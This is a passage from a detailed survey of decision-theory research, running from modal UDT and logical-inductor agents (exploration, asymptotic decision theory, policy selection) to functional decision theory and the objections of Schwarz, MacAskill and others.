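The function f must grow fast enough to leave room for proofs that certain other proofs exist, which are longer than the originals. Let E(n) bound the length of a proof that a given proof of *n* characters exists. Then f(k) must eventually outgrow E(c log *k*) for every constant *c*. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to *n* in a well-designed system, and in that case f only has to outgrow log *k*. For FairBot_k, p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with itself" and f(k) is *k*, which grows much faster than required.

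Critch also shows that two differently written programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The allowed proof length must grow with the length of the opponent's code. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the work in 2019, according to the bibliography of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

This removes the need for an oracle, but the agents still require a great deal of computation. The limit is on proof length, not running time, and the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. The theorem guarantees only that some threshold exists.

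Later work has mostly reused these results. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025) rederives cooperation between two FairBots in an appendix on programs that take other programs as input, using the 2014 argument from Löb's theorem. Slides from ITP School 2023, a school on proof assistants, present a machine-checked development of the underlying logic, GL, in the system HOL Light, with a procedure that decides whether a formula is a theorem. This development verifies the logic but not the theorems about modal UDT.

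### Chance, learning and other programs

Barasz and colleagues listed probabilistic reasoning among their open problems. Randomness in the world is the easier part to handle, since the agent can treat average payoffs as its outcomes. Demski suggested that when exact averages are too hard to calculate, the agent could look for provable lower bounds on them. But if there are infinitely many possible payoffs, a finite formula can no longer describe the agent, and it must go back to searching through proofs up to some limit.

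Uncertainty about mathematics is harder to accommodate, because a modal agent can use every theorem of PA but has no degrees of confidence between a proof and no proof. It cannot regard a statement as 80% likely, or think that an opponent's program will probably agree with its own. It also learns nothing from experience, because it starts with the complete source code of its world. If it can't prove what an action leads to, trying the action once won't change its later choices.

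The method also does not settle counterfactuals about other programs. For the program that always returns "Low", PA still proves every implication that begins "if it returns High". The same problem arises for some of modal UDT's own actions. When it checks the $10 bill first, it takes the $10 at every level, and PA proves that taking the $5 would yield any amount. This is harmless because the agent has stopped searching by then. But the theorems show only that the agent picks a good action, not what would have happened if it had picked another.

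## 2016–2018: agents built on logical induction

In September 2016, the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Modal agents lacked such a method. The probabilities are prices on a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 means a probability of 75%.

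Each day, a theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences, and the market sets a price for every sentence. A trader is a program that takes the day's prices and outputs orders to buy and sell. The size of each order must vary continuously with the prices. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose running time on day *n* stays below some fixed polynomial in *n*.

Many sentences are still undecided on any given day, so a trader's holdings have no single value. The definition values the holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it risks a limited sum and can gain an unlimited one. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

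Suppose a market kept selling shares for $0.40 in sentences of some easily recognized kind, and the theorem prover eventually proved every one of them. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, and then buy the next. Its profit would grow by $0.60 each time, without limit, and it would never risk more than $0.40. In a logical inductor, the prices of such sentences must therefore approach $1, possibly long before the proofs arrive. However, the criterion allows any finite number of mistakes and doesn't limit how long they take to correct.

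Logical inductors exist. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, states the theorem that for any theorem prover of this kind, some computable market meets the criterion.

### Pricing one's own decision

The sentences on the market can be about programs that consult the market. In a 2020 talk, *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms*, Garrabrant described a program that looks up the price of "this program outputs left", outputs "left" if the price is below one half, and outputs "right" otherwise. If the price were clearly above one half on infinitely many days, a trader could buy shares in "right" for less than $0.50 and collect $1 for each. If it were clearly below one half on infinitely many days, a trader could do the same with shares in "left". The price therefore converges to one half, and the market can't predict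 which output the program will give.

This seemed to supply what EDT had lacked in 2014. An agent that decides by reading the day's prices has not yet produced its output when the market sets them. The price of "the agent does *a*" can then be well above zero, which makes the conditional probability an ordinary ratio:

P*ₙ*(φ | A*ₙ* = *a*) = P*ₙ*(φ and A*ₙ* = *a*) / P*ₙ*(A*ₙ* = *a*)

Here P*ₙ* is the market on day *n*, A*ₙ* is the agent's output in the *n*th of an endless series of decision problems, and φ is any sentence. Logical inductor decision theory handles the *n*th problem as follows:

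1. Run the inductor up to day *n*.
2. For each action *a*, use the prices to calculate E*ₙ*(U*ₙ* | A*ₙ* = *a*), the expected utility given that the agent does *a*.
3. Return the action with the highest figure.

The agent in the *n*th problem cares only about that problem's utility, U*ₙ*. The earlier problems are included so that the inductor can learn from them.

### The $10 bill that the agent never takes

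*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, which Garrabrant had posted by May 2017, begins with the five-and-ten problem. An agent takes either $5 or $10, and its utility U*ₙ* is A*ₙ*/10, where A*ₙ* is the amount it takes, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent returns 5 if E*ₙ*(U*ₙ* | A*ₙ* = 5) > E*ₙ*(U*ₙ* | A*ₙ* = 10), and otherwise returns 10. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors the agent ends up taking the $5 forever instead of the $10.

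His argument uses conditional contracts. A conditional contract on the $10 bill pays the buyer the utility if the agent takes the $10 and refunds the buyer if it doesn't. Traders can build these contracts from ordinary shares. To bet on φ at price *r* conditional on X, a trader buys one share in "φ and X" and sells *r* shares in X. The trader gains 1 − *r* if both are true, loses *r* if only X is true, and breaks even if X is false.

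Now suppose that one trader starts out with nearly all the money on the market.

1. It uses conditional contracts to hold the estimate for the $5 at about 0.5 and the estimate for the $10 at about 0.
2. The agent compares the two estimates and takes the $5.
3. The contracts on the $5 pay 0.5, which is what they cost, so the trader loses nothing on them.
4. The contracts on the $10 are void, so the trader loses nothing on those either, even though its estimate was badly wrong.
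5. The trader is as rich as before, and it does the same in the next problem.

Another trader might buy the contracts on the $10 for almost nothing, since the bill is worth 1. But it only ever gets its money back, so it never becomes rich enough to move the price. Since no trader exploits the market, it is still a logical inductor. The argument assumes that each problem's results are known by the next day. If they take longer, the rich trader can bet on a sparser series of problems.

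The market's estimate has the same role as the spurious proof in older versions of the problem, but this version doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. The agent never sees what would happen if it took the $10. In the discussion after Garrabrant's talk, David Manheim compared this to a robot in Drescher's book *Good and Real* that won't cross an empty street because it has never crossed one and doesn't know whether it would get hurt.

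A commenter on the post suggested adding traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum. A reply objected that the rich trader loses money on bets about the $10 only if the agent sometimes takes it, so it isn't enough for the market to give that action a positive probability. EDT therefore had a problem beyond division by zero, since nothing ensures that a conditional probability is accurate even when it is defined.

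Another commenter pointed out that this example has an easy fix, because the theorem prover can quickly prove "if A*ₙ* = 10, then U*ₙ* = 1". If the inductor gives proved sentences probability 1 and obeys propositional logic every day, it has to value the $10 correctly. The same commenter saw the example as illustrating a harder kind of problem, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience. Those are the problems for which one would want an inductor.

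Garrabrant's result also doesn't show that every inductor goes wrong. In 2020, Sam Eisenstat asked what such an agent would do in a similar game, and Garrabrant answered that it depends on the inductor. Defenders of this sort of worst-case analysis say an inductor's ordinary behaviour is too hard to work out precisely.

### Taking the other bill now and then

The obvious repair is exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes each action whatever its estimated value. Garrabrant's version fixes a small number ε and puts two steps in front of the comparison:

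1. If P*ₙ*(A*ₙ* = 5) is below ε, return 5.
2. If P*ₙ*(A*ₙ* = 10) is below ε, return 10.
3. Otherwise, return whichever bill has the higher expected utility.

These steps resemble the chicken rule, except that they respond to a low probability instead of a proof. They also make the agent explore without randomizing. If the price of "the agent takes the $10" fell below ε, the agent would take the $10, and any trader who had bought a share at that price would collect $1. The price therefore settles around ε, and the agent takes the $10 about that often, at times traders can't predict.

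Suppose ε is 1% and the rich trader has to sell 1,000 conditional contracts in each problem to hold the estimate for the $10 near 0. Over 10,000 problems, the agent explores the $10 about 100 times. Each time, every contract pays $1, so the trader loses about $100,000 in all. The trader eventually runs out of money, however much it started with. The estimate for the $10 then rises to 1, and the agent takes the $10 except when it is exploring the $5. The agent then averages 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5 = $9.95 per problem.

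Garrabrant claims that the proportion of problems in which the agent has taken the $5 keeps returning to about ε or below. The proportion could be higher in between, so this is a little weaker than claiming a steady rate of 1%.

The cost of five cents is small here, but if one of the actions is a disaster, an agent that faces many decisions will eventually explore it. Garrabrant considered it a more serious fault that the agent now has two ways of arriving at an action, calculation and exploration, and the world may respond to them differently.

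His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the agent's own market:

U*ₙ* = A*ₙ* + 100 × P*ₙ*(A*ₙ* = 5)^1000

The agent gets the bill it takes, plus a bonus of 100 × p^1000, where p is the market's probability that it takes the $5. Let ε be 0.0001, and suppose the agent takes the $5 whenever it isn't exploring. Then p is 0.9999, the bonus is about 90.5, and taking the $5 yields 95.5. The market's prices don't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same when it explores the $10, and it gets 100.5. The agent learns that the $10 is worth 5 more and switches to it. The market's probability for the $5 then falls to about 0.0001, the bonus disappears, and the agent ends up with about 10.

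The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the agent occasionally defects to explore, which the opponent doesn't predict, and earns 3 instead of 2. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and each ends up with 1. Conditional probabilities were supposed to capture the correlation between the two players, but the agent estimates the effect of an action from exploratory rounds, where that correlation is missing.

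Bell, Linsefors and colleagues later proved a related result for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions are worth taking. They showed that learners of a common type can converge only to ratifiable policies, meaning those that choose only actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is not ratifiable, because the opaque box is full if the agent has that policy, and taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more.

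A predictor much stronger than the agent's market can predict when the agent will explore. That would fix the Newcomb example, because the agent would get the bonus when it explores the $5 and lose it when it explores the $10. But an environment that can recognize exploration can also penalize it, and a later argument called Troll Bridge starts from this possibility.

### Letting exploration fade

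An agent that explored less and less would behave better and better in the long run. *Density Zero Exploration*, an August 2017 write-up of an idea of Garrabrant's, explains why this is hard to achieve. Exploring with probability 1/2^*n* in problem *n* is too little. These probabilities add up to 1, so a rich trader that drives down the estimated value of a good action loses only a limited amount and can keep doing it.

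Exploring with probability 1/*n* may also fail, even though 1/*n* shrinks to zero while the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A trader could make the good action look bad only in problems 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores in the *k*th of these with probability 1/2^*k*, and those probabilities again add up to 1. The agent may therefore keep choosing wrongly in those problems, which might be the ones that matter most.

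Garrabrant gave a more extreme version in the discussion of his 2020 talk. Since a price triggers the exploration, traders can prevent it altogether on suitably rare days. One rich trader holds the estimate for going left at 0 on those days. A second keeps the price of "the agent goes left" just above the threshold, so the agent doesn't explore. A third holds the estimate for going right slightly above 0. If the days are far enough apart, the second and third traders lose only a limited total, and the first loses nothing because the agent never goes left.

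*Density Zero Exploration* fixes this by guaranteeing enough exploration on every set of days that an efficient trader could pick out. Each such set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the *k*th day in X, the agent adds p(X)/*k* to its probability of exploring. The total probability still goes to zero, but the sum of p(X)/*k* within any one set grows without limit, so a trader that specializes in that set eventually runs out of money.

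The guarantee holds only in the limit. If a set has weight 0.001, its contribution to the expected number of explorations doesn't reach 1 until the set has had about 10^434 days. The scheme also doesn't help if an action can permanently destroy all value, because the agent has to explore infinitely often but should never take that action even once. *A Difficulty with Density-Zero Exploration* (March 2018) raised another worry, about agents that learn only much later whether they explored. Its author then withdrew the worry as not very relevant, because it is enough to assume reasonably quick feedback on some days.

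In 2020, Ben Pace asked whether it was awful to need such a rule. Garrabrant agreed that it was, but said exploration seemed to be the best thing available against spurious counterfactuals.

### Knowing too much to keep a bargain

Garrabrant's second obstacle is a form of counterfactual mugging. Each problem has a bit b*ₙ* that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit before it chooses between the $5 and the $10. The predictor has a far more powerful inductor, but it learns the bit only much later. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus of up to 100 according to how sure the predictor is that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. With a perfect predictor and no exploration, the four possible policies do as follows:

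| If the bit is 0, take | If the bit is 1, take | Utility if 0 | Utility if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $5 | $10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| $5 | $5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| $10 | $5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which averages $57.50. The agent instead takes the $10 in both cases and averages $10. When the bit is 0 there is no bonus, and when the bit is 1 the agent cannot control what it would have done had the bit been 0. Exploration does not cause the failure this time, since the predictor is strong enough to foresee exploration.

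UDT handles cases like this by choosing a policy from the prior, but a logical inductor has no prior to go back to. Its beliefs on a given day are prices that depend on which traders have made money so far, not an original distribution conditioned on the theorems proved since. The agent learns the bit through the theorem prover, as it would the result of any calculation, so it needs to be updateless about computations as well as observations.

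Garrabrant admitted the problem may seem contrived, but he thought the same thing comes up all the time. People who don't know a secret sometimes refuse to say so, even though this hurts them socially, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do know one. Poker players do something similar. The agent is also dynamically inconsistent, because before learning the bit it would want to commit to the better policy.

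One early attempt used universal inductors, which leave open which logical theory is true. According to *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors*, the attempt failed because being updateless about which theory is true is not the same as being updateless about computations.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Jack Gallagher's asymptotic decision theory (ADT) avoids exploration by having the agent consider whole functions instead of conditional probabilities. An embedder is a function that takes any agent as its input and returns the utility that this agent would get. It is in effect a guess about how the world depends on whoever is deciding. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, from September 2018, describes a version that starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of simple strategies:

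1. For each embedder, check whether feeding in the agent itself gives the utility that the agent really gets, as far as the inductor can tell. Discard the embedder if it doesn't.
2. For each embedder that passes this "reality filter", estimate how much the agent could get by copying the best strategy on the list.
3. Choose the embedder that promises the most, and copy the strategy that does best in it.

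An embedder that predicts a higher payoff than the agent gets will fail the filter in later problems. The agent can also learn what a bad action leads to without taking it. For example, it can run the embedder on "always take the $5" and compare the market's estimate with the result.

The theory's main success was Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction for itself. An exploring agent learns to take both boxes, since the predictor is too weak to foresee the exploration. Under ADT, the agent compares what "always take one box" and "always take both" would earn if the predictor were predicting each one. The first would earn $1,000,000 and the second $1,000, so it takes one box. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives 90% confidence that the agent also refuses to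 pay in the blackmail case with the scandal, where EDT pays. In counterfactual mugging, however, the agent does not pay.

*Where Does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that two ADT agents would crash in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one embedder, the opponent is another ADT agent that knows which strategy it is facing. This opponent swerves if the strategy is "always go straight", so going straight looks best. The opponent reasons the same way, and both go straight. The embedder passes the filter because the filter tests it on the agent, not on the strategy that the agent ends up copying. One could change the filter to test that strategy, but this might turn ADT back into something like ordinary logical inductor decision theory.

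*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* disputes this. If the agent kept crashing, the embedder would keep predicting that the other driver swerves, so the filter would discard that embedder. The remaining embedders recommend swerving, so the agent can't settle on going straight. The outcome depends largely on how the embedder models the opponent, since an embedder that correctly predicts a crash when given the real agent would pass the filter.

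Other problems are harder to dispute. With infinitely many embedders, the agent's optimism never ends. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock. However many shocks the agent has received, some embedder would fit that experience and predict that the button will be pleasant from then on, so the agent would keep pressing it for ever. The theory also treats each choice separately, which doesn't work when one choice affects the next.

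The original paper's claim that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list turned out to be false. In one counterexample, another of the "evil" problems, Omega predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is also pretty, which makes it worth an extra $10. The agent always sees that the box it didn't take would have paid better, so it keeps changing its mind. It takes the pretty box about half the time and earns about $5 on average, whereas always taking the same box would earn about $500 against the same predictions.

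A more ordinary counterexample rewards the agent for making the same move as an opponent that has the same probabilities as the agent. The agent would win every time if it consistently played either move, but the original theory has it randomize between strategies of equal value, so it wins only half the time. In October 2018, a follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, recovered a positive result by adding a second filter and further conditions.

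### Letting an earlier stage choose the policy

Abram Demski's approach started from the observation in *Predictable Exploration* (October 2017) that exploration shows only what happens when an agent acts unpredictably. In Newcomb's problem and in many games, the agent needs to know what happens when others can see its choice coming. Demski wanted exploration to be predictable to other players without being predictable to the part of the agent that learns from it. His solution was to let an inductor that has run for only a short time make the main decision, as he set out in December 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017):

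1. Run the inductor for f(*n*) days, where f(*n*) is much smaller than *n*.
2. Use the prices on that day to choose a policy, with some exploration among policies. A policy here is a program that takes a market state and returns an action.
3. Continue running the inductor to day *n*, and give its prices to the chosen policy, which returns the action.

In the early stage, the agent decides how to use what it will learn in the later stage. This imitates UDT's choice of a policy before any observation, with an early market state in place of the prior.

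In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns to take the $10 because it explores different policies. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor is weaker than the agent at day *n* but can follow the agent's calculation for the first f(*n*) days, so the agent does best by predictably taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the best policy is to do so slightly more than 95% of the time. The agent then gets the million every time and an extra $1,000 almost 5% of the time. The agent also pays in counterfactual mugging when the "coin" is a mathematical fact, if that fact is too hard to work out in the first f(*n*) days.

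Proof-based agents can't easily do the same. Suppose that Omega fills the box if it can prove, in a system slightly stronger than PA, that the agent takes one box. An agent with a short proof search could stop early and take one box. But to choose this deliberately, it would have to prove both that it is still early enough for Omega to follow its reasoning and that Omega's proofs can be trusted. According to a comment under *Predictable Exploration*, limits of the kind Löb's theorem imposes make it very unlikely that any proof length allows both. An inductor can learn from experience to trust a stronger system to some extent, so it can reach a stage where both conditions hold.

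Demski also considered an agent whose creator wants flowers planted and runs the agent only if it would predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but never existing would be worse for it. The early stage chooses to plant them if it doesn't yet know whether the agent exists. This approach fails if the early stage's data include facts about itself or anything it has seen.

In all these cases, f has to be chosen well. If the early stage runs too long, its prices already reflect the fact the agent needs to ignore. If it is too short, its prices make little sense and it chooses a poor policy. A slower-growing f covers more cases, but the agent then takes wilder possibilities seriously and learns more slowly. Demski had no principled way to pick f. He called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", but said it solved more problems at once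 than any other trick he knew of.

It also fails in Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing. Once the early stage has chosen a policy, the agent can't think longer about whether it was the right one unless the policy provides for that. Richard Ngo later asked why one shouldn't use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage. Demski answered that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An agent that ignores too much could hand over control to beings we don't think exist, and one that ignores too little could miss chances to cooperate.

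Two other proposals from this period also have known or suspected flaws. Benson-Tilsen described a scheme for training an inductor's counterfactuals on the actions the agent actually takes, and warned that it probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals. *Logical Counterfactuals and Differential Privacy* (February 2018) proposed a definition meant to handle Agent Simulates Predictor, but its author later added a note that the article has major flaws.

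The experience changed what Demski expected from a theory of counterfactuals. An agent that is part of its world can't look at its decision problem from outside, as the problem's designer can. Demski came to think that the agent has only ordinary conditional probabilities, and that the closest it can get to the designer's view is to consult an earlier stage of its own reasoning, when it knew less. Each stage gives a different answer to what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, and in his view none of those answers is uniquely correct.

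## 2017–2020: functional decision theory and the philosophers' objections

Demski settled for ordinary conditional probabilities. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) instead assume that the agent already has the right logical counterfactuals, and they try to persuade philosophers that it should use them to make decisions.

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and to ask which output would have the best results, given that anything else computing the function would produce the same output. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because both displays depend on the same sum, although neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a clerk copies down what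 a calculator shows. Coincidental similarities don't count, so two calculators that both happen to be pink don't subjunctively depend on each other for their color, since painting one green would leave the other pink.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT in the same form as CDT. In simplified notation, an agent that has observed *x* picks the action *a* that maximizes one of these:

- CDT: E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
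- FDT: E(V | do(F(*x*) = *a*))

V is utility, and "do" is Pearl's operation of setting a node. The node F(*x*) stands for FDT's output on the agent's probabilities P, its graph G and the observation *x*. G therefore contains a node whose name refers to G. This is harmless, because the agent needs only a label for the output, and programs can contain descriptions of themselves.

CDT and FDT set different nodes. They also use an observation *x* differently, since a CDT agent updates its probabilities on *x*, while an FDT agent uses *x* only to identify the node to set. Both differences matter in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind.

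When CDT and EDT agents see that both boxes are full, they compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one and take both. The predictor can foresee this, so such agents nearly always find the second box empty.

An FDT agent sets the node F(full), and the prediction changes with it. Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes when the second one is empty.

- If F(full) is "one box", it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000*q* = $990,000 + $10*q*.
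- If F(full) is "both", it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000*q* = $10,010 + $990*q*.

Taking one box is better for every *q*. The agent sees a full box, but when it imagines taking both boxes, it imagines a world in which that box is probably empty.

All of this relies on G, which Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know how to construct. They first write FDT with an operator much like Arbital's triangle, admit that it isn't clear how to define one, and then require G as an input. They also aren't sure that Pearl's framework can represent logical dependence satisfactorily. Their formula is essentially the graph-based UDT of 2014 with actions in place of policies. They prefer policies but use actions for simplicity. Neither version includes a method for constructing the graph.

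They describe the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that may well be a contradiction. The comparison is of limited help because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent that is nearly sure it will take one box has to suppose that it takes both, which it has strong reason to think impossible.

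Yudkowsky and Soares also consider avoiding impossible suppositions by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is possible. But the predictor has predicted the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the action, the agent would have to imagine that everything predicting the old function behaves as if that function were the new one, which brings back the original problem.

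### An appointment with Death

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), Levinstein and Soares argue for FDT using cases on which they expect more agreement than on Newcomb's problem. The main one adapts a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in 1978. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. Yesterday he wrote down which city he would go to, based on a perfect prediction of where the agent would be. The agent can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and it values survival at $1,000.

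A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed. If it is 90% sure that it will stay, it is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so it values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. Deciding to flee makes it expect Death in Aleppo, and then staying looks better. On James Joyce's version of CDT, the agent keeps revising its beliefs until the two options are equal, which happens when it gives staying a probability of 50.05%. It may then do either, so it sometimes pays $1 to flee and still dies in Aleppo. An FDT agent sees that Death's location depends on its own output, so it stays and keeps the dollar.

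The philosopher Arif Ahmed made the case more awkward for CDT. In his version, fleeing is free, and the agent can buy a truly random coin for $1, whose result Death can't predict. Buying it gives a 50% chance of survival, worth $499 after the price. But the CDT agent thinks one of the two cities already offers at least an even chance, worth $500 or more, so it refuses the coin and dies.

One could answer that a better version of CDT would buy the coin. Levinstein and Soares therefore add a case that doesn't depend on how CDT handles instability. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus, where a person who dies gets to talk to the gods. After the cost of the climb, the payoffs are these:

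| Agent goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is worse than either city in every column, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. But Death is always where the agent is, so the only possible payoffs are 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. FDT and EDT therefore both recommend climbing Olympus.

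It is obvious how to draw the graph in all these cases, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* also contains two where it isn't. In one, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares treat psychopathy as a disposition to act in certain ways, draw an arrow from the decision function to psychopathy, and conclude that the FDT agent won't press the button.

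In the other case, an agent considers shooting a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more inclined to shoot and certain to miss. Levinstein and Soares point out that the lesion can't be a cause of the FDT node, because a function's output for given inputs is fixed. They instead have the lesion sometimes override the agent's deliberation. When the agent's deliberation determines the action, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so the FDT agent shoots.

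They acknowledge that one could model the button like the lesion, and that filling in the lesion case differently could change the right answer. The verdict depends on where the model's arrows are placed, and here only intuition guides their placement. They also concede that there is no full theory of counterlogicals, or of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together. They firmly require only that exact copies given the same input always change together.

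### Refusing to pay with the letter in hand

Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). His first objection is that FDT gives "insane" advice. For example, if a person can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

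Yudkowsky and Soares accept the consequence. In their version of the 2014 blackmail case, paying costs $1,000 and ignoring the letter costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability *e*, refusing costs $1,000,000*e* on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses whenever *e* is below 0.1%, even when it has the letter and knows the blackmailer has made this error. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

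A LessWrong reader tried to break the tie by suggesting that the person holding the letter might be only a hypothetical version of the agent, the one the blackmailer is thinking about. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz's most original case involves an agent who knows that having a child would make its life miserable, but who values existing, even miserably. It has reason to think that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, so FDT tells it to have one. One commenter replied that the story is contradictory because it requires an endless line of ancestors who all reason alike. Schwarz answered that he meant the father to have followed FDT only with some probability, which removes the contradiction. He added that he saw no statistical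 sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. In the blackmail cases, he grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents, but he thinks a designer could get the same benefit by giving a CDT agent some pride or some concern for others.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a choice between a Left box containing a bomb and an empty Right box that costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it had predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb. Under FDT, the agent should take Left, which means burning to death.

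MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which FDT violates. It says that an agent who is certain of each action's outcome should choose the action with the best one. Demski replied that the case starts too late, because a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and expected utility should cover all the ways things could have gone. Calculated this way, a policy of taking Left carries a 10^−24 chance of burning, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Taking Left is then better unless burning is worse than losing $10^26.

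Another commenter noticed that the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so an agent that sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake. UDT then takes Right, as other decision theories do. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

The dispute over these cases reflects a disagreement about whether to judge single acts or the kind of agent that performs them. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the debate as deadlocked.

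Yudkowsky and Soares had hoped to settle the dispute between decision theories by comparing how much their agents win. They claim that FDT appears to beat its rivals in all "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz objects that a causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the result also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which someone punishes anyone who acts as a copy of the FDT agent does, much like the "evil" problems that Fallenstein had proved unavoidable for modal agents. They consider this case intuitively unfair but have no general definition of fairness that excludes it.

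### What the agent would have to believe

Schwarz's other complaint is that FDT doesn't say how probabilities change when the agent supposes that a mathematical function has a different output. He gives three reasons to doubt that this is a minor omission.

One objection comes from mathematical practice. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept "if there were a largest prime, then B" for every B that they can derive, including absurdities. If FDT's suppositions work that way, explosion returns, because any statement would follow from supposing an output other than the actual one.

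Another objection concerns the agent's beliefs under the supposition. The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. It would then be certain of some claims but not of what follows from them, which ordinary probability theory forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility from conditions on preference and belief, covers FDT. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities after the supposition. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim more than against the project, since a logical inductor's probabilities aren't coherent on any given day either. However, a logical inductor has no rule for supposing things it has already refuted.

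His last worry is about scope. We have a fair idea of how to suppose that an event at a particular time went differently, but a claim about a function covers all times and places. If FDT had returned another answer in one problem, it might also have returned different answers in others. FDT could then recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This would work when the predictor has studied the agent, since a different agent would have led to a different prediction. It would also remove the absurd advice about children, because changing the agent wouldn't change its father. But for the same reason, it wouldn't change a twin who came to run the same function independently. FDT's supposition changes both the twin and the father, so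 anyone who wants to cooperate with the twin but reject the advice about children has to explain why the two cases differ.

### When two things compute the same function

MacAskill asks what makes it true that a predictor is computing the agent's function, since most predictors don't seem to be. A predictor might go only by nationality, knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. FDT then takes both boxes, because the prediction is merely correlated with the agent's choice, but MacAskill thinks the appeal of taking one box doesn't depend on the predictor's method. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT takes both boxes in a similar case, where the predictor looks only at eye colour.

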